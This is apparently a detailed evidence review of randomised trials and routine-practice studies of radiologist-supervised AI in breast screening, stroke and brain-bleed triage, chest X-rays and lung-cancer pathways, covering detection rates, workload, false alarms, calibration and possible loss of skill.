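For every 10,000 women, radiologists with AI found about 14 more cancers at screening, but only two fewer women had an interval cancer afterwards. Counting both kinds, the AI group had 420 cancers and the control group 355. Random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of women with cancer, so the control group probably had undetected tumours that matched most of the 65 extra cancers. Some of these would have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

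The same 65 cancers also inflate the improvement in sensitivity. If radiologists in the control group had found 65 more tumours of this slower kind without preventing any interval cancers, their sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to about 78%. More than half of the reported gain could have arisen this way.

The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets the small, invasive, node-negative tumours as a sign of clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is plausible, but a small tumour that has not spread may also be slow-growing. Later screening rounds offer a better test. If AI leads to earlier diagnosis of cancers that would have become dangerous, women in the AI group should then have fewer advanced cancers.

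### Which part of the change helped

In MASAI, a radiologist read every examination in both groups, but the AI group had fewer readings as well as AI assistance. Counting readings at consensus meetings, the control group had about 2.1 per woman and the AI group 1.15. The labour saving came entirely from cutting second readings.

The cut in readings fell on the examinations less likely to show a cancer, which in effect moved radiologists' attention to those most likely to show one. Among the first 80,000 women, 7% of the examinations in the AI group scored 10, and these contained 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found (85%). Two radiologists still read each of these examinations, with the program's marks to help them. The 92% of examinations that had a single reading contained the other 15% of the cancers. The program gave no score for the rest.

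AI assistance is the most likely reason for the higher detection, since removing readers would not normally find more cancers. The assistance consisted of the score, the marks, the separate worklists and the instruction to recall the riskiest 1%. MASAI tested these together, and it had no group with double reading plus AI or with single reading alone. A programme that adopts only the marks, or only the triage, may not get the same result.

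The workload saving also depended partly on the score threshold chosen to separate single from double reading. For this reason, the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* does not pool workload figures from different studies. A lower threshold would have saved less work in Malmö and might have found a few more cancers.

MASAI's 29% gain in cancer detection is also large compared with other research. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million screening examinations and found that AI-supported protocols detected about as many cancers as double reading (a ratio of 1.01). Some of those studies applied AI to old mammograms, which tends to hide a gain because nobody investigated the women whom only the AI would have recalled. Still, MASAI used one AI system, one make of mammography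 machine and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading centre, so its result is a good estimate for that setting but may be too high for others.

### Other screening trials

In January 2026 AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. The German PRAIM study was larger, but its radiologists chose whether to use the AI. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* lists randomised trials under way in Norway, Australia and the UK. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomed the start of recruitment for the UK trial, EDITH, but warned that the trial would not relieve the present shortage of radiologists.

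A second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, reported on 30 November 2026 but addressed a different question. The researchers used a program called AISmartDensity to calculate a risk score for women whose mammograms radiologists had read as negative, then randomised 1,315 women with high scores to an additional MRI scan or no MRI (Hall 2026, *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*).

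Over 27 months, the researchers counted cancers that screening had failed to catch early: interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. The rate was 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without. If the two groups were of similar size, that is about three women with MRI and 17 without, so the rate was clearly lower with MRI but the exact ratio is uncertain.

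Every woman in ScreenTrustMRI had a high AI score, so randomisation measured the effect of MRI, not of the AI. A group chosen by another method, such as breast density or family history, might have benefited too. The trial report compares its result with that of DENSE, an earlier trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. MRI prevented 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women in ScreenTrustMRI and 4.1 in DENSE. This suggests that the AI picked a group with more to gain, but the trials ran in different countries and women were not randomised between them.

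ScreenTrustMRI also used the software in a way that the usual review condition doesn't provide for. The radiologists had already read the mammogram and found nothing to act on. The AI's score then led to a second, more sensitive scan to check the result, without the radiologists having to agree with the score. This arrangement suits predictions that a radiologist can't verify from the original image, which Hill had identified as harder to supervise.

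#### What carries over to American screening

American clinics could not achieve MASAI's 44% reduction in reading workload, because only one radiologist reads each examination there already. A clinic that copied the whole procedure would do more work than it does now, since the examinations with the highest AI risk scores would need a second reader.

The gain in detection might carry over to single reading. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. If AI-supported reading with little more than one radiologist per examination does better than two radiologists, it should outperform one radiologist by even more. A Korean cohort study of single reading, included in the *Ten Years* review, provides some direct evidence, though it was not randomised. Radiologists in that study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women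 with AI and 5.01 without.

There are also reasons for caution:

- American radiologists recall around 10% of the women they screen, roughly five times as many as in MASAI. They may already be recalling many of the women whom AI would flag, and they have more room to be drawn into extra false alarms.
- Most American centres use tomosynthesis, the three-dimensional form of mammography, while MASAI used ordinary two-dimensional images.
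- Swedish readers could send a doubtful case to a consensus meeting, which American practices seldom have. It kept some of the software's false marks from becoming recalls.
- A Swedish radiologist who overrules a flag has less reason to fear a lawsuit than an American one.

American clinics adopted older mammography software without a randomised trial, and it increased false positives. PRISM, an American randomised trial announced in 2025, is designed to test AI with single reading. Until PRISM has results, claims that supervised AI improves American breast screening depend on extrapolation and non-randomised studies.

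### Stroke alerts

Juan Carlos Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues tested stroke triage software at four centres in the Houston area and published the results in JAMA Neurology in 2023. In their stepped-wedge design, every hospital started without the software, and the hospitals switched it on one after another in random order. The software searched CT angiograms for a blocked large artery and sent alerts to the stroke team's phones. The team could also use it to message each other.

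The analysis covered 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, in which a specialist removes the clot through a catheter. Of these, 140 arrived before the software was turned on and 103 afterwards. With the software, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). Most of the reduction came after the CT scan, when an alert could have an effect. The time to clot-dissolving drugs did not change, which makes sense because doctors can give those drugs without waiting for the angiogram.

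The results for patients' health were inconclusive. The odds of being able to live independently after the stroke were 1.3 times as high with the software, but the confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 4.0, a range that includes both a large benefit and serious harm. McNamara and colleagues cite the trial among studies showing the potential for faster turnaround and "improved outcomes", but it showed improvement only in treatment times.

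A trial of this size could not have shown a difference in disability. The estimate used in the FDA scientists' queue model implies that treating patients 11 minutes earlier would leave about 3% of them less disabled. Detecting an improvement of three percentage points would take around 4,000 patients in each group. The case that stroke alerts improve health therefore combines this trial's evidence that alerts bring treatment forward with other research indicating that earlier treatment reduces disability. Both claims are reasonable, but nobody has observed both effects in one trial.

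Because the software connected the team as well as detecting blockages, a messaging system without image analysis might have saved some of the same time. The trial also measured only patients who had the procedure, so it could not show whether alerts led doctors to treat people they would otherwise have missed, or whether a missing alert delayed anyone.

### Bleeding on head CT

There is much less randomised evidence on triage of brain bleeds. In 2018 Joseph Titano and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York ran a randomised, blinded trial of a program that sorted head CTs by urgency. The program raised alerts far faster than radiologists could work through the scans, but the trial took place in a simulated clinical environment, so no patient's treatment depended on the alerts.

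In 2020 Axel Wismüller and Larry Stockmaster described a small randomised trial on emergency head CTs in clinical use, in which AI flags were associated with shorter reporting times. Neither trial measured deaths or disability. Reporting time is also a weak guide to when a bleeding patient is treated, because emergency doctors and neurosurgeons often look at the scan themselves and act before the report is ready. At best, these trials show that AI changes when a radiologist reads a scan, the first of the three levels of effect.

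### Chest X-rays in emergency departments and health checks

Two trials from Seoul had opposite results. Both tested AI software that marked suspicious findings on chest X-rays while a radiologist read them.

Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues (2023) randomised 3,576 patients who came to an emergency department with acute respiratory symptoms. The duty radiologists' sensitivity for clinically relevant abnormalities was 67.2% with AI and 66.0% without. Their false-positive rate was 19.3% with AI and 18.5% without. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the trial found no effect on the radiologists' decisions or on diagnosis.

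Ju Gang Nam and colleagues (2023) randomised 10,476 people having a routine health check. Radiologists using AI reported nodules that needed follow-up in 0.59% of people, compared with 0.25% for radiologists without it. Eight people in the AI group and none in the control group had a reported nodule that turned out to be malignant. The share of X-rays reported as positive was similar, at 2.3% with AI and 1.9% without.

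The difference between the settings is a plausible explanation. In a health check almost every X-ray is normal, a nodule may be the only abnormality, and a radiologist reading hundreds of normal films can easily overlook it. With emergency patients, the radiologist knows from the symptoms what to look for, and the X-rays often show fluid or inflammation that is easy to notice but hard to classify. A program that draws attention to small abnormalities therefore helps more in health checks. However, eight cancers is a small number, and the trial did not follow patients long enough to show whether finding them prolonged anyone's life.

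### LungIMPACT

The British LungIMPACT trial tested whether moving suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue helps. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) covers 93,326 X-rays that family doctors had requested at five English hospital trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. A program called qXR analysed every X-ray, and the radiologist or specially trained radiographer who wrote the report could always see its marks. The researchers randomised only the prioritisation, so that a suspected abnormality sent a notification to the worklist for immediate reporting on some days and not on others.

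Prioritisation shortened the median time to a report from 47 to 34 hours, but the median wait for a CT scan was 53 days in both groups. That figure includes many scans unrelated to the X-ray. Among the relevant scans, which were those done within 14 days, the median wait was eight days in both groups. The 558 people with lung cancer were diagnosed after a median of 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without. Time to treatment and cancer stage did not differ significantly.

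A saving of 13 hours is about 1% of a 46-day wait, and patients still had to wait for a CT appointment, a clinic and a biopsy. National guidance asks for the CT on the same day as the X-ray if possible, but only 88 patients had a same-day CT with prioritisation, and 84 without it. The confidence interval for the time to diagnosis includes a reduction of up to 17%, or about eight days. The interval for the time to CT is much narrower and excludes a reduction of more than 7%.

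Faster reporting can shorten the time to a lung cancer diagnosis, according to *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (2022), an earlier trial without AI by some of the same researchers. Radiographers reported X-rays immediately, and patients with a suspicious result could go straight to a CT scan. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days, though only 49 patients had cancer. LungIMPACT permitted the same immediate review in both groups but did not require it. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals in this setting should not pay for prioritisation, and suggest that an AI flag might be useful if it triggered an immediate human check and then a fixed set of further tests.

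#### How the reporters used the AI's findings

LungIMPACT also recorded what the software and the human reporter each concluded about the patients who turned out to have lung cancer. These figures provide real values for the assisted-sensitivity formula, although they do not come from the randomised comparison.

| | Report abnormal | Report normal |
|---|---|---|
| AI abnormal | 450 | 53 |
| AI normal | 22 | 33 |

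The software found something abnormal in 503 of the 558 patients, a sensitivity of 90%. Reporters agreed that the X-ray was abnormal in 89% of those cases (a), and found an abnormality in 40% of the cases that the software had called normal (b). The software and reporters together had a sensitivity of 85%, five points below the software alone. The 40% is close to the share of Lunit's missed cancers that British mammography readers caught (39%).

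This does not mean that the software should have worked alone. "Abnormal" here means any finding, including an enlarged heart, and the AI flagged so many X-rays as abnormal that its result differed from the report on 30% of them. The reporters dismissed most of its false alarms quickly. Some of the cancers were probably not visible at all, and in retrospect the researchers knew of only a few definite mistakes by reporters.

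The 53 patients whose X-rays the AI flagged but the reporter passed as normal had a median time to diagnosis of 106 days, compared with 38 days when both had found an abnormality. Reviewers also re-examined 26,505 X-rays on which the AI and the report disagreed. The paper's detailed results list actionable findings in 4,994 of these (19%), most of them minor matters for the family doctor. The abstract gives a total of 6,750, but that includes 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.

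### Which effects the trials found

| Trial | What differed between the groups | Radiologist's decision or timing | Diagnosis | Patient's health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | AI-guided single or double reading, against double reading | 44% fewer readings, same false alarms | 29% more cancers at screening, no proven fall in interval cancers | Not measured |
| ScreenTrustMRI | MRI or no MRI after a high AI score | Not compared | Far fewer cancers found late | Not measured |
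| Houston stroke trial | Alerts on or off | Treatment 11 minutes sooner | Not measured | Inconclusive |
| Seoul emergency X-rays | AI marks or none | No change | No change | Not measured |
| Seoul health checks | AI marks or none | More nodules reported | Eight lung cancers against none | Not measured |
| LungIMPACT | Priority for flagged X-rays or none | Reports 13 hours sooner | No faster, same stage | Not measured, same time to treatment |

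The most convincing diagnostic gains came from screening, where disease is rare and easy to overlook. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar pattern beyond radiology, with the strongest evidence of benefit in mammography and in colonoscopy, where software points out polyps during the examination. Both trials of alerts saved time, but only the Houston stroke trial led to earlier treatment. A stroke team can act on an alert within minutes, while lung cancer patients have to wait for a clinic appointment.

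### Rare harms and the missing arm

Randomised trials measure common effects well but are poor at detecting rare harms. If a certain kind of harm never occurs among n patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n. For the 103 stroke patients treated with the software on, that is 3%. For MASAI's AI group it is about 1 in 18,000, which is reassuring, but only for harms that someone would recognise. If a radiologist cleared a scan with a visible cancer because it had a low score, that cancer would be counted among the 82 interval cancers, and the total can't show why it was missed.

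The trials also tested fixed versions of the software. MASAI used Transpara 1.7.0 throughout, and LungIMPACT allowed no updates to qXR. Hospitals that buy these products now will often get newer versions, which may be better but which no trial has tested. Lång and colleagues have stored the MASAI mammograms so that they can run later versions on them, which will show how the scores change but not how radiologists would respond. They also warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely on AI more over time. The radiologists in MASAI used it for 20 months, and rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with it, so they stayed in practice at reading without it.

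None of these trials had a group in which the AI's result was accepted without a human reading the images. They compared supervised AI with no AI, or with AI used differently, so they cannot measure what the required review adds. Lång and colleagues thought it important that radiologists made the final decision, partly because the law on using AI as a standalone reader was unsettled.

The results for MASAI's first 80,000 women give some idea of what review contributed. The software flagged 490 examinations as extra high risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, of whom 136 had cancer. They dismissed the other 301 flags, although they had been told to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Recalling everyone with that flag would have raised the recall rate in the AI group from 2.2% to 2.9%. Some of the 301 women may have had a cancer that the radiologists missed, but most of the extra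 recalls would have been needless.

Review added far less for examinations with low scores. Radiologists read 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers, about one for every 5,000 readings. At 50 examinations an hour, that is about 100 hours of reading for each cancer. Some of the six women may have reported a lump, and a programme could have picked those women out without anyone reading their mammograms. But the count doesn't include cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed, and the radiologists knew that the scores were low, which may have made them search less carefully.

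Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing AI alone. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*, AI by itself performed comparably to two radiologists. But radiologists read the same mammograms, so no woman depended on the AI alone, and the study could not show what happens without radiologist review.

A trial could fill the gap by randomising only the low-score examinations to one reading or none. It would have to be very large, because at MASAI's rate, radiologists would find only about 20 cancers even with 100,000 such examinations in each group.

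## Studies of supervised AI in routine practice

In routine practice, hospitals buy AI software and radiologists use it as they see fit, sometimes for years, whereas in a trial researchers decide who reads with the AI and how. Studies of routine use can cover more patients than a trial and reveal habits that a trial would prevent, but the patients and radiologists with AI may differ from those without it. The longest record comes from American mammography, where radiologists began using detection software in 1998.

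### The first mammography software

The FDA approved R2 Technology's ImageChecker that year, after promising results on selected sets of mammograms. The program marked suspicious areas, and the radiologist decided whether any needed more tests. This was supervised use in today's sense. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes how quickly such software spread. In 2001 American radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

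Joshua Fenton, a family physician at the University of California, Davis, led the first large study of computer-aided detection in everyday mammography, published in 2007. It covered 429,345 screening mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities adopted the software during that time, so the researchers could compare each of them with its own earlier results and with the other 36 facilities. After adoption, the recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

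Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the facilities saw only 156 cancers after adopting the software, so the change could be due to chance. Defenders of the software could also object that many of the radiologists were still learning to use it, and that they were reading film rather than digital images.

Lehman and colleagues analysed 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, about four-fifths of them with computer-aided detection software. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, while specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations both with and without the software. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results.

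The most worrying result was that 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without had a sensitivity of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advised caution about this subgroup because radiologists may have used the software more often on difficult cases. They also estimated that Americans were spending over $400 million a year on the software. Fenton's commentary on the study, *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, called on Congress to end Medicare's coverage of the software and argued that society should hold back broad investment in new medical technology until large studies show that it works in practice.

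#### Why the software failed to help

On the most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues considered, the old programs would help a radiologist find one more cancer per 1,000 women, while placing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on the same women's images. A radiologist who dismisses thousands of marks for each useful one will probably come to ignore them. That could explain why recalls rose in the 2007 study but not in the later one. Once radiologists ignore the marks, the software no longer causes extra recalls, but it also loses any benefit it had.

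Radiologists who ignore the software's marks can still be reassured by the absence of marks. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to call certain visible lesions abnormal if the software had left them unmarked. The British screeners who read with Lunit's program, a modern product, did the same.

The old software did better in a British trial that used it in place of a second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports the randomised trial, which included 31,057 women and compared one reader using the software with two readers without it. The single reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers, with a recall rate of 3.9%, and the two readers found 199, with a recall rate of 3.4%. The software may have suited specialist screening readers better than general American practice, but the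 two countries differed in so many ways that the reason is uncertain.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* explains that modern programs learn what cancer looks like from large collections of images, whereas the old ones relied on features that engineers had chosen. Modern programs can also raise far fewer false alarms, as the largest study of their use in routine screening illustrates.

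### PRAIM

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report on the German PRAIM study in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The study included 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In German screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and it goes to a consensus conference if either finds it suspicious. The AI software was Vara MG, made by the Berlin company Vara, which employs some of the paper's authors.

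Vara MG has two functions. Normal triaging tags the examinations that look least suspicious, 57% of the total in PRAIM, and radiologists can see the tag in their worklist before they open the images. If the radiologist has read an examination as normal but the software rates it highly suspicious, the safety net shows an alert that marks the suspicious area and prompts her to reconsider. She can accept or reject the alert. About four in ten examinations get neither a tag nor an alert.

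In the AI group, radiologists saw the safety-net alert on 2,233 examinations and changed their assessment on 1,077. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one cancer for every 11 alerts. The 204 cancers made up 12% of the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed them, but the second radiologist may have flagged some of the same women anyway.

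The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Some of the women in those cases may have had cancer, and only follow-up can show how often the radiologists were wrong.

#### How the radiologists chose

For each examination, each radiologist chose whether to use Vara's viewer or the site's existing one. The AI group consists of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers used Vara's viewer, including 107,769 for whom both did. Radiologists therefore used the AI for about 40% of all individual readings, although it was available for every one.

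Some radiologists read the examinations tagged as normal in Vara's viewer, where a separate list let them go through these quickly, and then switched to the old viewer for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer couldn't enlarge all four images at once for part of the study, and because marks made in one viewer didn't display properly in another at the consensus conference. This switching left the AI group with too many examinations that had a low chance of cancer. The researchers hadn't foreseen this, and they changed their analysis plan to deal with what they call "severe selection bias".

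| PRAIM, per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment estimates how likely each examination was to be in the AI group, based on which radiologists read it and whether it had a normal tag. It then gives the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group. If a pair of radiologists used the AI for 90 of 100 examinations tagged normal, each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other ten gets a weight of 0.9, so each group has a total weight of 9.

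Adjustment raised the estimated gain in detection from about 8% to 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and changed the recall rate with AI from higher than without it to slightly lower. The main results therefore depend heavily on the adjustment. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* objects that radiologists who opted for AI may differ from those who did not. The weighting addresses much of this objection because it balances the two groups for each combination of readers.

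The choice of examinations is harder to correct for because the adjustment uses only two categories, tagged and untagged. If radiologists moved the most suspicious untagged examinations to the old viewer, the study would understate both cancers and recalls in the AI group, even after adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues checked their method by analysing a sham intervention, which should have no effect, and estimated an effect of 0.8%. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check can't rule out a bias more than half as large as the reported gain.

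#### Which cancers the radiologists found

With AI, radiologists found one more cancer per 1,000 women, and more than half of this gain was in situ disease (1.4 per 1,000 with AI, 0.8 without). The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Radiologists found fewer grade 3 invasive cancers, which tend to grow fastest, with AI (0.6 per 1,000) than without it (0.8). That difference is barely statistically significant and is one of many subgroup results, so it may also be due to chance. But it is a reason to wait for data on interval cancers, which the 2025 report does not include, before calling the extra detection a benefit.

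The normal tag may also have made radiologists less careful. Among tagged examinations, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations in the AI group, or 1.3 per 10,000, and 25 in 107,164 in the control group, or 2.3 per 10,000. At the control group's rate, they would have found 36 in the AI group. Radiologists in the AI group spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged examination and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert.

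These are raw counts of a few dozen cancers, and different radiologists contributed to the two groups. Even if the tag did cause radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the safety net found many more. However, the safety net does not require the tag. A programme could use the alerts without telling radiologists in advance which examinations look normal, though it would save less time.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. Vara obtained a certificate for autonomous use in 2026.

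### Paired readings and before-and-after comparisons

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used AI on every mammogram from 15,356 women in a German screening unit, so radiologists couldn't choose which cases got it. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and Transpara, the program used in the MASAI trial, acted as a third reader. Any of the three could send a case to the consensus conference, where radiologists made the decision.

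The two radiologists found 105 cancers and recalled 689 women. Adding the AI raised these figures to 115 and 838, or about 15 more recalls for each additional cancer. The conference also had to discuss 2,264 cases instead of 1,403. All nine additional invasive cancers were a hormone-sensitive, slowly dividing type that usually has a good prognosis. The AI missed 13 cancers that a radiologist found, four of them triple-negative, a more aggressive type. In this unit, the AI mostly added less dangerous cancers and missed some of the most dangerous ones that radiologists found, although the numbers are small.

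Because the radiologists read without seeing the AI's result, the study also shows how far their errors overlap with the software's. An average radiologist missed 23% of the 115 cancers and the AI missed 11%. If their misses were independent, they would both miss the same cancer in about three cases. They did so in four or five, so their misses were close to independent. The true overlap must be larger, because the 115 exclude cancers that all three readers missed.

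*The AI-STREAM Study*, a Korean cohort study of single reading, also used a paired design. Radiologists read each mammogram alone and then reread it with AI. Among 24,543 women, they found about 17 more cancers with AI. This order keeps the AI from influencing the first reading. But a radiologist who knows a second reading is coming may search less carefully the first time, and a second look may find more cancers even without AI. Both effects would make the AI seem more helpful than it is.

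A paired study from March 2026 tested an AI strategy in which no radiologist read the low-risk examinations, about two-thirds of the total. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls by nearly as much, but these results don't measure supervised use.

#### Before and after

The largest American comparison covers 109 sites in four states. Radiologists used a DeepHealth detection and diagnosis program, which then sent possible misses to a breast imaging expert for a second review. Cancer detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose from 10.6% to 11.1%, or about five more recalls per 1,000 women. This is a better trade-off between cancers found and recalls than the old software offered.

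The sites introduced the AI and the expert's extra review together, so their effects can't be separated. According to DeepHealth's *Increasing cancer detection in dense breasts*, the two groups were also screened in different periods, the earlier group from September 2021 to May 2022 and the later group from August to December 2022. Women who attend in different seasons, or who had put off screening during the pandemic, may not have the same risk of cancer.

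*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports more favourable figures from Denmark. After a screening programme there introduced AI, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading work fell by a third. Better equipment, new staff or a change in the women attending could explain part of this before-and-after difference. Radiologists recalling women more readily would not easily explain it, because that would normally increase false positives.

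*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM and the Danish comparison, and finds 22% more cancers with AI. For randomised and paired studies the increase is 13%, with a confidence interval that includes a decrease. The review treats the gap as a sign of confounding. The non-randomised studies may well be biased, but this comparison doesn't show it. MASAI, the only randomised trial in the comparison, found 29% more cancers, which is above the non-randomised average. The 13% is lower because it also includes a study in which AI replaced one of two readers, a use the review advises against.

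#### When the software meets new equipment

Routine use also exposes calibration problems that a trial with one make of scanner can miss. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a British regional programme where the AI would have recalled 48.3% of women at the manufacturer's recommended threshold. Local calibration lowered this to 13.0%, but a later software upgrade on the mammography machines roughly tripled the rate.

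Google's system had a similar problem when researchers ran it at 12 sites of England's health service without letting it affect care. The scores shifted, and the researchers had to reset the threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Required review limits the harm because a radiologist can dismiss the false alarms. But if the software flags half of all women, its flags are nearly useless, and checking them takes up the time the software was meant to save.

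### Triage of lung clots and brain bleeds

Most studies of triage software in hospitals measure how quickly radiologists get to urgent scans. Steven Rothenberg and colleagues at the University of Alabama at Birmingham published one of the more careful ones in *Radiology* in 2023. Radiologists first read 503 CT scans for lung clots without AI, and a few months later read 1,023 with a triage program. The average wait for scans that showed a clot fell from 21.5 to 11.3 minutes.

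Thoracic radiologists reread all the scans to establish the right answer. Without AI, radiologists missed 9 of 73 clots (12.3%), and with it they missed 10 of 163 (6.1%). The difference was not statistically significant. Halving the miss rate would be important, but the study was too small to confirm or rule out a reduction of that size.

Kiran Batra and colleagues in Dallas reported in 2023 that the average time to a finished report for lung clots also fell, from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. In Basel, however, Schmuelling and colleagues (2021) found that nine months after the hospital installed its AI software, there was no significant change in how quickly radiologists communicated the result or how long patients stayed in the emergency department.

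The evidence of benefit is weaker for brain bleeds. Cody Savage and colleagues, from the same Alabama department as Rothenberg, studied 9,954 head CTs and reported in 2024 that the average time to a report for scans with a bleed was 147.1 minutes without AI and 149.9 minutes with it. The radiologists' accuracy was above 99% in both periods, which left almost no room for the software to improve it.

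#### Why some hospitals saw no change

One reason is how the hospital delivers the alert. Thomas O'Neill and colleagues, also in Dallas, introduced a program that detects brain bleeds in three steps and published the results in 2021. The first step, a pop-up window on a side monitor, and the second, a mark beside the scan in the worklist, had no effect on waiting times. The wait became shorter only when the worklist began moving flagged scans up automatically. Flagged scans then waited 12.0 minutes, compared with 15.5 for the others.

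The time saved also depends on the length of the queue. The FDA scientists' model predicts almost no saving when radiologists are free to read a scan as soon as it arrives, and the Chicago data matched that prediction. In O'Neill's study, the biggest savings were for scans ordered as routine. Emergency head CTs are already near the front of the queue, so a flag can't move them up much.

The choice of endpoint can also hide or exaggerate an effect. A radiologist who sees a bleed may phone the emergency doctor long before the report is final, and at a teaching hospital a senior radiologist may check a trainee's draft before it is finalized. A triage flag doesn't shorten either step. None of the five studies showed that patients lived longer or recovered better.

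False alarms are another drawback. In 2021, Andrew Voter and colleagues in Wisconsin reported that a brain-bleed program run on 3,605 emergency head CTs had a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 97.7%. Despite this good accuracy, about one flag in five was false. The program also missed 27 of the 349 bleeds, which radiologists catch through the required reading of unflagged scans.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

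Required review depends on the reviewer's ability to find disease without the software's help. If long use of AI weakens that ability, review becomes less effective over time, and a trial lasting a year or two could easily miss the decline. The best-known evidence on this question comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI marks suspected growths on the video as the doctor works.

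In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The decline remained after adjustment for differences between patients.

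Lost skill is one explanation, but the study can't separate it from other things that changed at the same time. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over more than 2,000 procedures.

The results with AI are another reason for doubt. After AI's introduction, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with it and 22.4% without it, compared with 28.4% before. If AI helps, as most colonoscopy trials have found, something else probably lowered detection both with and without it. The busier schedule or a change in the patients could have done so. Severe loss of skill could have too, but it would have had to outweigh the AI's help within weeks.

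A decline may also reflect a change in attention rather than a loss of skill. A doctor who is used to seeing marks on the screen may wait for them even when the software is off. The patient is no better off, but this habit might disappear after a few sessions without AI, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

Some evidence from radiology, however, suggests that the old mammography software did not erode radiologists' skill. The 107 radiologists who read both with and without it used it for a median of 93% of their examinations, yet they did better on the mammograms they read without it. They may have kept their skill because the software's marks were wrong too often to depend on. Radiologists would have more reason to rely on better software, so this finding may not apply to it.

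A stronger test would be to follow radiologists for several years and regularly give them cases without AI. Screening programmes could do this cheaply by switching the software off for a random sample of examinations, which would also show how much the AI was contributing.

### How much radiologists use AI

The risk to skill and the benefit to patients both depend on how often radiologists use the software. In a 2020 survey by the American College of Radiology, about 30% of radiologists said they used AI in practice. In a 2024 survey of the European Society of Radiology's members, 48% of the 572 respondents said they did, and another quarter planned to. Radiologists with an interest in AI are more likely to answer such surveys, so the true shares were probably lower at the time, though they have probably risen since.

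Insurance claims suggest much less use. Kevin Wu and colleagues searched American claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for procedures that involve AI. Only two uses, assessing coronary artery disease and screening for diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 claims. But claims miss most radiology AI, because insurers rarely pay for it separately and the hospital pays for it instead.

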